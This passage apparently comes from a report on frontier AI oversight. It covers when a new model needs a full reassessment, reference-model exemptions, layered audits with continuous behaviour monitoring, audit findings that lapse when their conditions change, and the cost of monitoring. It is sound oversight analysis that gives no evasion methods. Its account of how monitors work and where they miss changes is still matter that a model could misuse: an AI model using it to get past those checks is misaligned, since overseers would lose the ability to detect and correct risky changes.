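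Developers should also compare each result with the last full assessment instead of the last short test. Otherwise, small gains could each look harmless while adding up to a large one. The Code lets a developer skip some duties for a model that is no riskier than a reference model, but it guards against this buildup by requiring that the reference itself passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must also have no known difference in affordances that is likely to increase the risk materially, so low benchmark scores alone aren't enough.

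Short tests will still miss some dangerous changes. If they detect 80%, the rest will go unnoticed until another trigger applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends combining several kinds of check. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt separate reviews, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes. Every audit finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer held.

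In the example, the finding might be "acceptable without stored passwords, and with at most 2.5 million tokens per task". Adding stored passwords would then invalidate it immediately, with no argument about whether the change was material. Choosing the conditions is difficult because conditions that are too narrow will make findings keep lapsing for trivial reasons, while ones that are too broad may cover set-ups that nobody tested.

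Continuous checks can be expensive too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. That may be reasonable for models that can break into well-protected systems, but it would be hard to justify for a shop's chat service.

OpenAI has since proposed outside audits that don't depend on a release date. According to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, auditors would check whether evidence supports OpenAI's safety claims and whether the company kept to the stated conditions during training, testing and use. They could also investigate serious incidents, and their findings could change a particular model's safety case. In September 2026 OpenAI was still discussing pilot projects with several organisations.
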